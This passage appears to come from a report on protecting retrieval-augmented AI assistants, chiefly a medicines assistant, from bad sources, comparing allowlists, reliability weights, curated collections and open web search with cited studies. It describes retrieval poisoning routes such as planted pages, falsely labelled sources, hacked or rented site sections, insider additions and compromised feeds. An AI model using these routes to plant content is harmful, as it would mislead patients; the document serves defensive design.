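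Even a single bought link can greatly increase a site's trust under TrustRank. In the AltaVista test, each seed site had a trust of at least 0.15/178. If a spammer bought one of 50 links on a seed site, the link would pass on at least 0.000014. TrustRank gives the spammer's farm no trust of its own, but the farm still multiplies incoming trust by about 3.6, as it does with PageRank. The target would end up with about 0.00005, roughly 1,600 times what each site would have if all 31 million shared the trust equally.

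### Reliability weights in re-ranking

A private document collection may have no links, but its operator usually knows what kind of source each document came from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to use that knowledge. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

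score = similarity × reliability weight

The hand-chosen weights are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Multiplying similarity by weight, a forum post with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.36, while a government leaflet with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.54.

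Their collection held 120 health documents, including ten deliberately misleading ones that they had written and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten questions, the system picked the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. Across the resulting 50 places, the weights raised the number of relevant documents from 24 to 36 but reduced the number of misleading ones only from 16 to 14.

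The weights reduced the number of misleading documents for four questions, made no difference for four and increased it for two. Both questions about drug interactions were among the four with no change. Misleading documents took two of the top five places with or without the weights. That is a poor result on the subject of concern for the medicines assistant, especially as every misleading document was correctly labelled as unreliable. The test was also tiny, and the researchers didn't check whether the differences could be due to chance.

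An attacker who gets a false label accepted can benefit from the weights. If the forum post were accepted as peer-reviewed, its score would rise from 0.36 to 0.855. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested documents with falsely reputable labels and found them harder to suppress. The AI-generated label may be the least useful in practice, since few people who publish AI-generated text to deceive will label it.

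Reliability weights can also lower the ranking of good sources. A pharmacist's blog post that answers the exact question might have a similarity of 0.85 and a weighted score of 0.425, while a general government page with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.45. Narrowing the gap between the weights would help the blog post, but in a comparison on four of the questions, a narrow range of weights raised the share of relevant documents from 0.50 to only 0.55, while the original range raised it to 0.80. The weights are probably best for choosing between pages that answer a question similarly well.

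### Who does the rating?

To choose the seeds and weights, an operator can use its own editors, buy ratings from a company or ask a language model.

Editors who know the subject can judge whether a page's claims are right, but they are slow. Gyöngyi spent weeks on his sample, and the team acknowledged that having one of its own members judge the sites could bias the results. He also left 43 sites unrated, mainly East Asian ones that he couldn't read in translation. A health service with patients in several languages would face the same difficulty.

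Commercial ratings cover more sites and have a stated method. At NewsGuard, for instance, journalists score news sites against published criteria, such as whether a site corrects errors and discloses its owner. Those criteria measure a publisher's general conduct, so a site could score well and still be wrong about a herbal interaction. A company that rates news sites may also not have rated the small shops and blogs that fill the search results for supplements.

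A language model can rate thousands of pages overnight, and can assess each page as well as the site. But it judges a page by text that the page's author wrote, possibly to get a high rating from a model. A model that relies on earlier information about a site may miss a change of owner. A model can also wrongly label something as illegitimate, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with a real program.

Agreement between raters can look better than it is. About 82% of the usable sites in Gyöngyi's sample were good. Two raters who each approved 82% of sites at random would agree about 70% of the time by chance. If two real raters agreed on 85% of sites, they would have covered only half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

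(85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.5

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. The operator of the medicines assistant could have two pharmacists rate the same 100 pages, calculate their kappa, then check whether a language model agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, because they learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

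Conservative US politicians have accused NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets, which the company denies. A gap in average scores can't settle this, because it could come from bias or from real differences in accuracy. A fairer test would give raters the same articles without the publishers' names and see whether the gap shrinks. For a medicines assistant, the more likely bias is against small publishers, foreign-language sites and anyone without an institution behind them. The operator can check for this by having a pharmacist read a sample of rejected pages of each kind and count the good ones.

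### A good site can hold a bad page

Most ratings apply to a whole domain, the name in a web address, because there are far fewer domains than pages. A domain's rating therefore averages over many pages that the assistant's users will never need. Suppose 200 of a newspaper's 10,000 pages are sponsored. A rater who sampled pages at random would find about 98% of them sound. But if only 30 of the site's pages discuss herbal sleep aids, and 24 of those are sponsored, 80% of its pages on that subject are advertising.

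Gyöngyi couldn't classify 22 sites that hosted personal pages as good or bad, because each had a large, uncontrolled body of writers. A careful article with an open comment section presents the same problem, so the article and the comments need separate ratings. If the system stores both as one document, the comments get the article's rating.

Publishers also rent out sections of their sites to outside companies, whose content then ranks well because of the publisher's reputation. The search industry calls this parasite SEO, and Google calls it site reputation abuse. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of a coupon section on a national newspaper's domain and casino reviews under a university's address. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), a publisher can't fix the breach by moving the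 content elsewhere on the same domain. An operator therefore can't rely on a section's address to tell who wrote it.

An expired domain keeps its old links, and perhaps its old rating, after a stranger buys it. The medical charity's lapsed domain would pass most checks based only on the name. A change in the registration record, or a long gap in the site's archived copies followed by a new subject, is a reason to vet the site again.

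Hacked official sites are harder to detect because the owner hasn't changed. If an attacker breaks into a neglected part of a hospital's site and uploads a page about the capsule, that page has a real hospital address. The hospital's staff may not notice it, since no other page on the site needs to link to it and the attacker can show it only to crawlers. An operator could look for approved sites that suddenly publish on an unfamiliar subject, and ask the hospital about any such page before using it.

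The unit to vet is the smallest part of a site that one group of people controls. On a regulator's site this may be the whole domain, while on a newspaper's site it may be the health desk's articles, excluding the comments. These judgments are the basis for a permitted list.

### What Google's spam rules contribute

An assistant built on a commercial search engine inherits some vetting from it. Google changed its definition of spam on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its spam policies cover AI answers. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that spam used to mean deceiving users or manipulating search systems into "ranking content highly". The definition now also mentions "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

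The policy page also discourages inauthentic mentions, meaning efforts to get a brand talked about in blogs, videos and forums so that AI features pick it up. PPC Land notes that Google's enforcement tends to lag behind its rules. Google announced its rule on site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it manually that May, but automatic detection was still developing in 2025. Fake mentions are a newer problem than fake links, which Google took years to get good at detecting.

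Google enforces these policies through manual penalties and through automatic systems such as SpamBrain, which it improves from time to time in "spam updates". Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026) lists one that ran from 24 to 26 June 2026 and others in August and September. Outsiders know little about how much any of them achieved. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) reports that Google wouldn't tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the September update affected.

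There is a little evidence that a fall in search rankings carries over to AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) reports on six sites that the search consultant Lily Ray tracked during a more general ranking update that month. She looked at sections made up of thousands of near-identical pages. Their search visibility fell quickly, and she saw similar drops in how often AI Overviews and AI Mode cited them. She didn't name the sites, and this wasn't a spam update, so her findings are only a hint about what the June update did to AI answers.

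Spam rules also don't cover a lot of harmful material. The seller's truthful page that omits blood thinners may break none of them. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches in January 2026 after The Guardian found inaccurate health information in them. An operator can't count on a newspaper to find the errors in its own assistant's answers.

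The rules an operator inherits also depend on its search supplier. An operator that uses a search engine other than Google inherits that engine's rules, and one that searches its own copy of the web inherits none. Google's policies forbid operators from collecting its results with automated queries.

### The dispute with European publishers

Demoting pages in search results affects which publishers earn money, and some publishers believe that Google's rule on site reputation abuse punishes honest ones. News organisations commonly earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual penalty could remove one of these sections from search almost overnight.

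The European Commission opened a case against Google in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of large technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy* explains that the law requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions in search, including ranking. Breaches can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Pandu Nayak of Google replied that the investigation "risks rewarding bad actors and degrading the quality of search results", as quoted in EUobserver's *EU probes Google for punitive demotions of news rankings*.

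Google offered changes to its search spam policy in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), and put a new arrangement into effect on 30 August. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that manual penalties under this policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Elsewhere the penalties still apply. Eligible publishers who dispute a penalty can now go to mediation if they have already asked Google to reconsider.

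Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new one. "Repeal" overstates the change, since Google has kept the rule and changed its effect in Europe. The Commission had hoped to finish the case within 12 months, but it doesn't appear to have formally closed it as of late November 2026.

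Rented sections mislead readers who trust the newspaper's name, but a sponsored article can be accurate, and a penalty on the whole section punishes it along with the rest. Separation seems the better remedy in principle, because it removes the borrowed reputation without adding a punishment. Rijo notes that the section may rank about the same either way. Google hasn't said how long separation takes, so in the meantime a rented section may keep an advantage in Europe that it has lost elsewhere.

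When an operator gets its results from Google, the same question can now return different pages depending on where the search is made. A health service in Dublin should therefore find out which country its supplier searches from, and run its tests from there too.

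## Building a restricted set of sources

Restricted retrieval lets an assistant search only the sources its operator has vetted and approved. This list of approved sources, called an allowlist, is much harder to evade than a blocklist, which names the sources to exclude. An attacker can get around a blocklist by setting up a new website in an afternoon, but can't add that site to the operator's allowlist. However, an allowlist also excludes every good source that nobody thought to add.

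### Four designs

| Design | What an attacker must do | What still gets through | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web with a blocklist | Publish on any site that isn't on the list | New sites, and posts on sites too useful to block | Constant additions |
| Live search limited to an allowlist | Get text onto an approved site | Comments, sponsored articles and hacked pages on approved sites | Regular re-vetting of every site |
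| Licensed or curated collection held locally | Get a document through the import process | Errors and outdated advice in approved documents | Licences, imports and reviews |
| Approved sources first, then the open web with a label | Target questions that approved sources can't answer | Planted pages on those questions | The approved sources, plus a rule for when to search outside them |

A blocklist is most effective when it covers whole platforms. Blocking the capsule seller's website achieves little, because the seller can register another address for a few dollars. If the list covers the forums and video sites where anyone can post, it stops the cheap method that the Fudan team used, but it also removes the pharmacist's forum reply.

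With a live allowlist, the operator gets a new safety warning as soon as the regulator publishes it. The operator also gets every other change to an approved site just as quickly, including changes made by a hacker. If the regulator moves to a new web address, its pages drop out of the results, and the operator may not notice.

A local collection changes only when the operator imports something, so a false edit on an approved site does no harm unless an import copies it. However, new information also has to wait for an import. With monthly imports, a new warning takes about 15 days on average to reach the assistant, plus review time.

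The tiered design sends the most vulnerable questions to the open web, because the questions approved sources can't answer are often data voids. In the invented trial attack on the medicines assistant, planted text reached 40 of the 500 supplement answers each month. Suppose approved sources can answer 300 of the 500 questions, and 30 of the 40 affected answers are among the other 200. Searching approved sources first would then protect only ten of the 40 answers. An attacker can also push a question to the open web by coining a product name that no approved source contains.

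Readers of the other 30 answers depend on the label. Software should add it rather than the chatbot, because software can record which search returned each passage, and the chatbots in the data-void tests usually gave no warning. Outside material should also have its own paragraph, because readers can't tell which part of a sentence came from the regulator if it mixes sources.

### What commercial search tools let a developer restrict

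An operator can use an allowlist without building its own search engine. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a filter that takes up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a similar filter for Claude, which accepts only one kind of list per request. The limits below for Perplexity and xAI come from third-party documentation (TanStack and LangChain's *Interface XAIResponsesWebSearchTool*) and may be out of date.

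| Search tool | Most entries in a list | Smallest unit the filter can name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | Subdomain |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Section of a site, for searches only |
| Perplexity | 20 | Section of a site |
| xAI | 5 | Domain |

Five domains might be enough for a narrow assistant that relies on one regulator, but an assistant that covers medicines and supplements in several countries would need more.

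Anthropic's search and fetch tools behave differently when an operator wants to approve or block only part of a site. The search tool accepts an entry for one section, such as a newspaper's health section. The fetch tool, which opens a page in full, compares only the domain, so an entry that names a section never matches. If the health section is on an allowlist, Claude can find its articles but can't open them. If it is on a blocklist, its pages disappear from the search results, but the fetch tool can still open them.

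Filters may also fail to block some sites. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, or 6%. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, but operators can check their own systems. OpenAI can return every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, and a few lines of code can reject an answer that used an address not on the operator's list. Checking what the model read is harder with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each search result has a readable address and title, but the page's content is encrypted except for the passages Claude cites.

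OpenAI also offers a mode that searches only saved pages, with no live access. OpenAI decides which pages to save and when to refresh them, so this mode isn't a curated collection.

A health service should also check where its users' questions are sent. According to Microsoft's *web search* documentation, the company's Data Protection Addendum doesn't apply to data sent to Bing through the tool. If the assistant also reads private records, OpenAI advises developers to search the public web in a separate request, which limits what a planted instruction could reach.

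### From users' questions to a collection

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, who often lack specialist training and a reliable internet connection. The assistant runs entirely on an Android device and searches a local collection of 63,650 passages from 87 documents. It gives the best three passages to a small language model and cites them in its answer. It remains a research prototype. A planned trial with midwives didn't take place, and language models did most of the scoring.

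The operator should start by listing the questions people ask, in their own words and languages. Ren had no questions from Zanzibar and tested the assistant mainly on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, along with a general set of health questions. The midwives speak Swahili, but the project withdrew a bilingual version of the assistant's instructions because nobody had tested it in Swahili.

Next, the operator chooses sources that could answer those questions. The Zanzibar collection includes guidelines from the World Health Organization (WHO) and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, field manuals for clinics with few resources, and Tanzanian and Zanzibari standards. Local documents can supply a protocol that the international ones lack. Licensing restrictions kept out some valuable reference books.

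The operator also has to choose which parts of each document to include. The Zanzibar collection contains textbooks and exam materials, and one of the three places in the search results for a clinical question went to a study exercise in which students had to find out the treatment for a condition. Such an exercise can be useless as evidence even if it comes from an excellent publisher.

Software then divides the documents into passages. Ren split them at headings instead of page breaks and attached the parent headings to each passage, so a list of warning signs still includes the name of its drug.

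### Auditing coverage

Coverage is the share of users' questions for which the permitted sources contain an adequate answer. To estimate it, Ren ran the 312 Kenyan questions through seven search methods and pooled the top 20 passages from each. A language model graded the passages from 0 to 6. For 96.5% of the questions, at least one passage scored 3 or more, meaning it had some useful content. For 89.4%, at least one scored 5 or more, meaning it was complete and specific. The collection therefore lacked an adequate answer to about 11 questions by the lenient standard and 33 by the strict one.

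The strict figure is the better guide where wrong answers do harm, because a passage can be useful without giving the dose. Both figures are more favourable than what the assistant gets, since it receives three passages from one search method, while the audit covered up to 140. On the Kenyan questions, the assistant's three passages averaged only 2.13 out of 6.

A search can miss the right section even when the collection contains it, as two test questions about the same pregnant patient show. One called her condition "severe nausea" and the other used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". The first wording retrieved a textbook's section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs and the tests she needed. The second retrieved the same textbook's definition of the condition, the student exercise and a general passage from another source, so the answer recommended "an antiemetic"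 (a drug against vomiting) without naming one.

An operator should therefore audit each question in several wordings. Ren suggests rewriting questions into the collection's vocabulary before searching, though the project hadn't tested this. Two re-rankers that the project trained raised the share of useful passages on its own benchmark from 49% to between 72% and 79%, but they didn't improve the answers to the Kenyan questions.

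Retrieval didn't improve the average answer. With the final instructions, the model's answers included 27.9% of the facts on the experts' lists with retrieved passages and 32.8% without them. Ren keeps retrieval mainly because a midwife can check a cited passage, and because the collection may contain a local protocol that the model never learned.

Overall coverage can also be high when coverage of one subject is poor. Suppose the medicines assistant's approved sources cover 98% of the 9,500 questions it gets each month on prescription and pharmacy medicines, but only 60% of the 500 on supplements. Overall coverage is 96.1%, yet the assistant has no adequate source for 200 of the supplement questions.

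### Audits without labelled data

Measuring retrieval usually requires labelled data, meaning questions for which people have marked every relevant passage. Few operators have such data, and it goes out of date whenever the collection changes. *Re:CAP*, by Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2026), presents a method that needs no labels.

The audit begins with an ordinary question and the assistant's answer. A language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved passages cover, then writes five follow-up questions on topics that seem to be missing. Each must contain a name, number or date from the original question or answer, to keep it on topic. The assistant's own search system runs the follow-up questions, and another model judges whether each new passage adds anything. The cycle repeats until a round adds nothing new or it reaches a limit, normally three rounds.

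For the blood-thinner question, the original search might return passages about the capsule's dose and its effect on sleep. A follow-up question that names the capsule's main herb might then retrieve an interaction warning from the same collection.

Joshi and colleagues tested the audit by removing known relevant passages from the original search results, and it found at least 98% of them again. They also ran it on 200 questions from each of two live systems. More than three-quarters of the topics it listed came from the follow-up searches. Human readers reviewed a sample of 180 documents that the audit found on live systems and judged that 73.9% added information the original answer lacked.

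Extra information isn't always an improvement, since someone who asks about one interaction doesn't need everything the collection holds on the herb. The audit also reported gap rates of 99% and 96% on the two live systems, so the rate could barely rise if the search got worse. A pharmacist would have to read the gaps and decide which ones matter. At the live systems' median cost of about $1.70 to $1.80 a question, auditing 200 supplement questions would cost roughly $350, not counting the pharmacist's time.

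The method can't find documents that aren't in the collection. If nobody imported anything about the capsule's herb, every follow-up search returns nothing and the audit shows no gap. To find such omissions, the operator can have a pharmacist write down the few facts that a good answer needs, then search for each fact by several methods. Another easy way to find possible omissions is to review the questions that the assistant declined to answer.

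### Controlling changes and recording versions

Once the collection covers enough questions, the operator has to keep other people from changing it. One staff member should propose each document and another should approve it. Automatic imports should go to a holding area, where a person can see what changed since the last version before the assistant can search them.

The operator should also store a record with each document. An invented record for the regulator's leaflet might look like this:

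| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Regulator's name and the leaflet's web address | Lets staff trace a claim |
| Edition | Version 7, 3 March 2026 | Reveals superseded copies |
| Checksum | Code calculated from the approved file | Reveals any later change |
| Approval | Names of the two members of staff | Helps an investigation |
| Next review | 3 March 2027 | Prompts someone to look for a new edition |
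| Licence | Free to copy with attribution | Prevents a forced removal later |

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different code, so the operator can tell whether a file still matches the approved version, but not whether that version was correct. Ren publishes the Zanzibar collection as numbered releases with a checksum for every document. Each passage also comes with its source, page number and an identifier calculated from its text.

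These identifiers are most useful after something goes wrong. If a guideline turns out to be incorrect, the operator can remove its passages, return to an earlier release and, if it has kept logs, find every answer that used those passages.

Review dates take more work. If the medicines assistant holds 3,000 leaflets and a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check each, a yearly review takes 500 hours. Software could compare each leaflet with the regulator's current version, so that the pharmacist checks only those that have changed. If 15% change in a year, checking those 450 would take 75 hours. Subjects that change quickly, such as newly approved drugs, need more frequent reviews.

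### When the collection has no answer

The operator must decide in advance what the assistant does when its sources don't cover a question. The Zanzibar assistant's original instructions led it to answer 32.7% of the Kenyan questions with little more than advice to see a doctor. New instructions told the model to give first-line treatment advice before any referral and never to decline a clinical question. If the retrieved passages are irrelevant, the model must say so and answer from established medical knowledge.

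Those evasive replies fell to 3.2%, and the share of expert-listed facts in the answers doubled from 13.9% to 27.9%, but the share of answers rated potentially harmful rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. That may be a good trade for a nurse facing an emergency with no specialist nearby, but probably not for a member of the public with a pharmacy close by.

If the medicines assistant's sources do not cover the capsule, its reply should say so. Saying "I found no interaction with blood thinners" instead could persuade someone to take it. The reply should also tell the user to ask a pharmacist before combining the capsule with blood thinners.

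Detecting that the collection can't answer a question is harder than wording the reply, because a dense retriever always returns something. Ren tested whether the retriever's similarity score could reveal a poor match. The score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time. The strictest cut-off tested kept 11% of the passages. More than half of these still fell short of the strict standard, and the cut-off discarded about three-quarters of the passages that met it. A tiered system that relies on this score to decide when to search the open web would often choose wrongly. The operator could have a second model judge whether the passages answer the question, but would have to test that model on questions the collection is known not to answer.

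### Risks that remain

An allowlist that approves whole domains also admits whatever outsiders can write on them. The sample code in OpenAI's guide allows five medical sites, including ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies. Organisations that run trials write their own entries there, so the capsule's seller could register a study of "morning clarity" and describe the product in its own words. A filter that automatically includes subdomains also admits forgotten ones, which an attacker may be able to take over. Approving only the necessary sections of a site helps where the tool permits it, and a local collection can leave out comments and submitted entries.

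Retracted and outdated documents can do harm even without an attacker. A journal may retract a paper months after the operator copied it, and the copy won't show the retraction. A new edition of a guideline may enter the collection while the old one stays. The operator can check for retractions automatically and delete the old edition whenever it imports a new one, but current documents can also conflict. Ren found 16 cases in which retrieved passages gave contradictory advice. One WHO document defines the active phase of labour as starting when the cervix has opened to 4 cm, and another says 5 cm. A field manual advises repeating emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, while WHO advises it only within two. Clinicians should decide whether the assistant should follow the local document, follow the newer one or present both.

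Insiders, such as a member of staff with a grudge or a consultant whom the seller also pays, already have access to the collection and could add a plausible leaflet. The five texts that PoisonedRAG adds per question would make up only 0.008% of a collection the size of Zanzibar's, so nobody would notice the growth. Requiring a second approver forces the insider to deceive or recruit a colleague, and the approval record shows whose documents to re-examine afterwards.

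A compromised feed delivers bad text through a supplier the operator trusts. A checksum doesn't help if the operator calculates it after the file arrives, because it will match the attacker's version. A digital signature from the publisher protects the file on its way to the operator, but not if the attacker has broken into the publisher's system. Holding back unusual changes, such as a deleted warning or fifty new documents in one night, gives someone time to phone the publisher. Hosted search tools can also have their own feeds. OpenAI's tool draws on live third-party data for sports, weather and finance, and labels it in the list of sources. Anyone building a financial assistant should test whether an allowlist blocks those feeds.

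Finally, the model can ignore the approved sources and answer from memory. By default, OpenAI's tool lets the model decide whether to search, although a developer can require it. Anthropic says Claude answers questions about "established facts" directly, and these might include well-known drug interactions. What a model remembers comes largely from the open web, so a planted claim in its training data could reach a user even if the operator's collection doesn't contain it.

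Even a model that searches and receives the right passages may add to them. Ren gave the Zanzibar assistant's model highly relevant passages for 2,989 questions. With the final instructions, 3.3% of its answers contradicted the passages or made an unsupported clinical claim. That count misses some errors. An attempt to correct for them raised the figure to 23.1%, but Ren considers this estimate unreliable because it penalised long answers for sound details that weren't in the passages.

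Another small model gave more complete answers but was more dangerous with the same approved collection. A language-model judge marked 11 of its 312 answers as likely to harm a patient who followed them, and a second model also marked about ten of those. Errors of this kind across the tests included a syphilis treatment at about a tenth of the correct dose.

An operator can test how much its assistant relies on memory by deleting the interaction leaflet from a private copy of the collection and asking about the blood thinner again. If the assistant still describes the interaction, and no other document mentions it, the answer came from the model.

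## Choosing between open and restricted retrieval

A restricted assistant leaves some questions unanswered, while an open one answers some of them from bad sources. Few researchers have measured both problems on the same questions. In the most direct comparison, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a public service in Iceland before its relaunch.

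### Two ways of answering the same questions

The service, Evrópuvefur, answers the public's questions about the European Union. The University of Iceland runs it with state funding and was reviving it for a referendum, set for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume EU membership talks. The team generated 287 questions from material in the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once drawing on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the web. For the web searches, the models had instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages.

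Five social science students who knew European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each answer as a whole and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Cited at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Used relevant sources (only answers that addressed the question) | 78% | 65% |
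| Publishable after minor edits (only answers that addressed the question) | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and 35% figures aren't directly comparable. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag a curated article only as outdated, because the service's editors had already approved it. Nobody checked whether the curated articles were slanted.

The curated mode failed mostly for lack of material. Its articles stopped in 2013, and the debate had changed since then. Of its answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the articles didn't contain enough information. Einarsson and colleagues think this is close to what a public service should do, and I expect most readers would prefer it to a confident guess. The 48.5% therefore reflects one neglected collection, and a collection kept up to date could do much better.

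Even so, the open web was more useful than the 35% figure suggests. About 65% of the web answers had no flagged source, and 93% of those addressed the question. That is roughly 60% of all web answers, still more than 48.5%. These answers are hard to identify because answers with flagged sources read about as well and kept to the subject about as closely. An editor who checked only the text would therefore miss many of the bad sources.

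### What the reviewers meant by trustworthy

Einarsson and colleagues say the definition of a trustworthy source is contested, and they don't settle on one. They distinguish edited journalism, which follows editorial standards and covers several sides of an issue, from outlets that mainly express a viewpoint. The reviewers objected to sources on largely similar grounds. Of their 77 written comments on web sources, 17 objected to a partisan outlet, 16 to an opinion piece, and 15 to a second-hand report when the original was available. One reviewer treated odd formatting as a sure sign of unreliability. Another flagged an expert's blog because it gave no references, but admitted this was a matter of judgement.

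A flag therefore records doubt about a publisher or a type of writing and doesn't show that the answer was wrong. Reviewers judged 84% of the answers with flagged sources to be free of hallucinations, against 92% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so it is unknown how far reviewers would have agreed. They could also see which mode had produced each answer, and the team concedes that people might suspect specialists in EU affairs of favouring the EU. The 35% is best read as the share of web answers whose sources one informed reader would have objected to, which is still a serious problem for a public body during a referendum.

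Asking the model to prefer good sources did little. In a separate test using the same questions, sites on a trusted list received 21% of the citations when the instructions included the list and 12% when they did not. An operator that wants an allowlist therefore has to enforce it in the search tool.

### A vetted cancer site against Google

In Japan, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, made a similar comparison for cancer. They put 62 questions from the public to chatbots that used the National Cancer Center's information site, Google's results, or no sources at all. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect facts or unsupported claims that could harm a patient. These are the results for GPT-4:

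| Source | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center's site | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Google | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| None | 62 | 23 | 39 |

Google produced eight more answers in total and eight more with a hallucination. With the older GPT-3.5, Google produced more answers without a hallucination (36 versus 28), but also more with one (14 versus two).

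The researchers deliberately chose half the questions from subjects that the Cancer Center's site doesn't cover. The restricted chatbot answered none of these 31. The Google chatbot using GPT-4 answered 16, and six of those answers contained hallucinations. One question asked which mushroom works best against cancer, a topic that attracts sellers but gets little attention from hospitals. The Google chatbots named turkey tail, a claim the researchers classed as having no evidence.

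The team ran its tests in 2024 on models that are now old, and one person did most of the classifying. The restricted chatbot failed to answer nine questions that its site did cover, so poor searching explains some of its unanswered questions. Current systems should do better.

### When the collection is good and the answers aren't

Restriction can mean anything from one document to millions, and the choice between those may matter as much as the choice between open and closed. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, a paper on a chatbot called Guide-RAG, compared six set-ups for questions about long COVID:

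- no retrieval
- one clinical guideline
- the guideline and three systematic reviews, which summarise many studies
- the 110 works that the guideline cites
- PubMed, a database of more than 39 million biomedical citations
- a web search with instructions to use only peer-reviewed medical publications

GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. The small collection, a guideline with three reviews, won 57.5% to 65% of its overall comparisons. But a specialist had written only 20 questions, so a 65% win rate is 13 wins out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least that many heads about 13% of the time. The overall ranking also left out web search, because the scoring required the retrieved passages. The result is weak evidence for a small collection over a large one, and it doesn't rank either against the open web.

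One pair of answers is more informative than the scores. When asked about problems with the autonomic nervous system, the PubMed version recommended exercise training, based on a respectable review that had taken the advice from other diseases. Long COVID specialists warn against standard exercise programmes because they can make symptoms worse. Nobody had planted this harmful advice. The version using the smaller collection advised tailoring any activity to the patient.

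A well-chosen collection can also make answers worse. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements on answers to 200 questions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Only 22% of the top 16 passages retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question.

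Kim and colleagues' results show that a reputable collection does little good if the search returns the wrong parts of it. The results aren't evidence for open retrieval, because the study didn't test the open web. The collection must also suit the questions. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that retrieval from about 160,000 textbook passages lowered accuracy on one set of medical questions, whichever method the researchers used. A better-matched collection raised accuracy on another set.

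Widening the search isn't a reliable fix either. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, used retrieved evidence to check medical claims that chatbots had made. GPT-5.4 caught 25.6% of the errors clinicians had marked when it used a fixed medical collection, and 17.4% when it used Google results. Both figures are poor, and the study tested fact-checking rather than answering patients, but it is some evidence that more sources don't necessarily give a better answer.

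### The Cornell blocking test

A compromise between an allowlist and the whole web is to search everything except the sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had attacked. They blocked eight domains (Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora) and ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

| Average per report | Nothing blocked | Eight domains blocked |
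|---|---|---|
| Sources retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A language model gave the quality scores for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. To measure diversity, the team turned the sources into vectors and subtracted their average similarity from one, so sources that all resembled each other would score near zero.

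Blocking pages of user-generated content stops this attack by definition, since the planted text sat only on those pages. The quality score fell by only 0.04, or 1% of the scale's range, but Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that their measures are not sensitive enough to detect the loss. The quality score mostly reflects how well the language model writes, and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about a first-person account. Blocking removes real community expertise along with the planted text.

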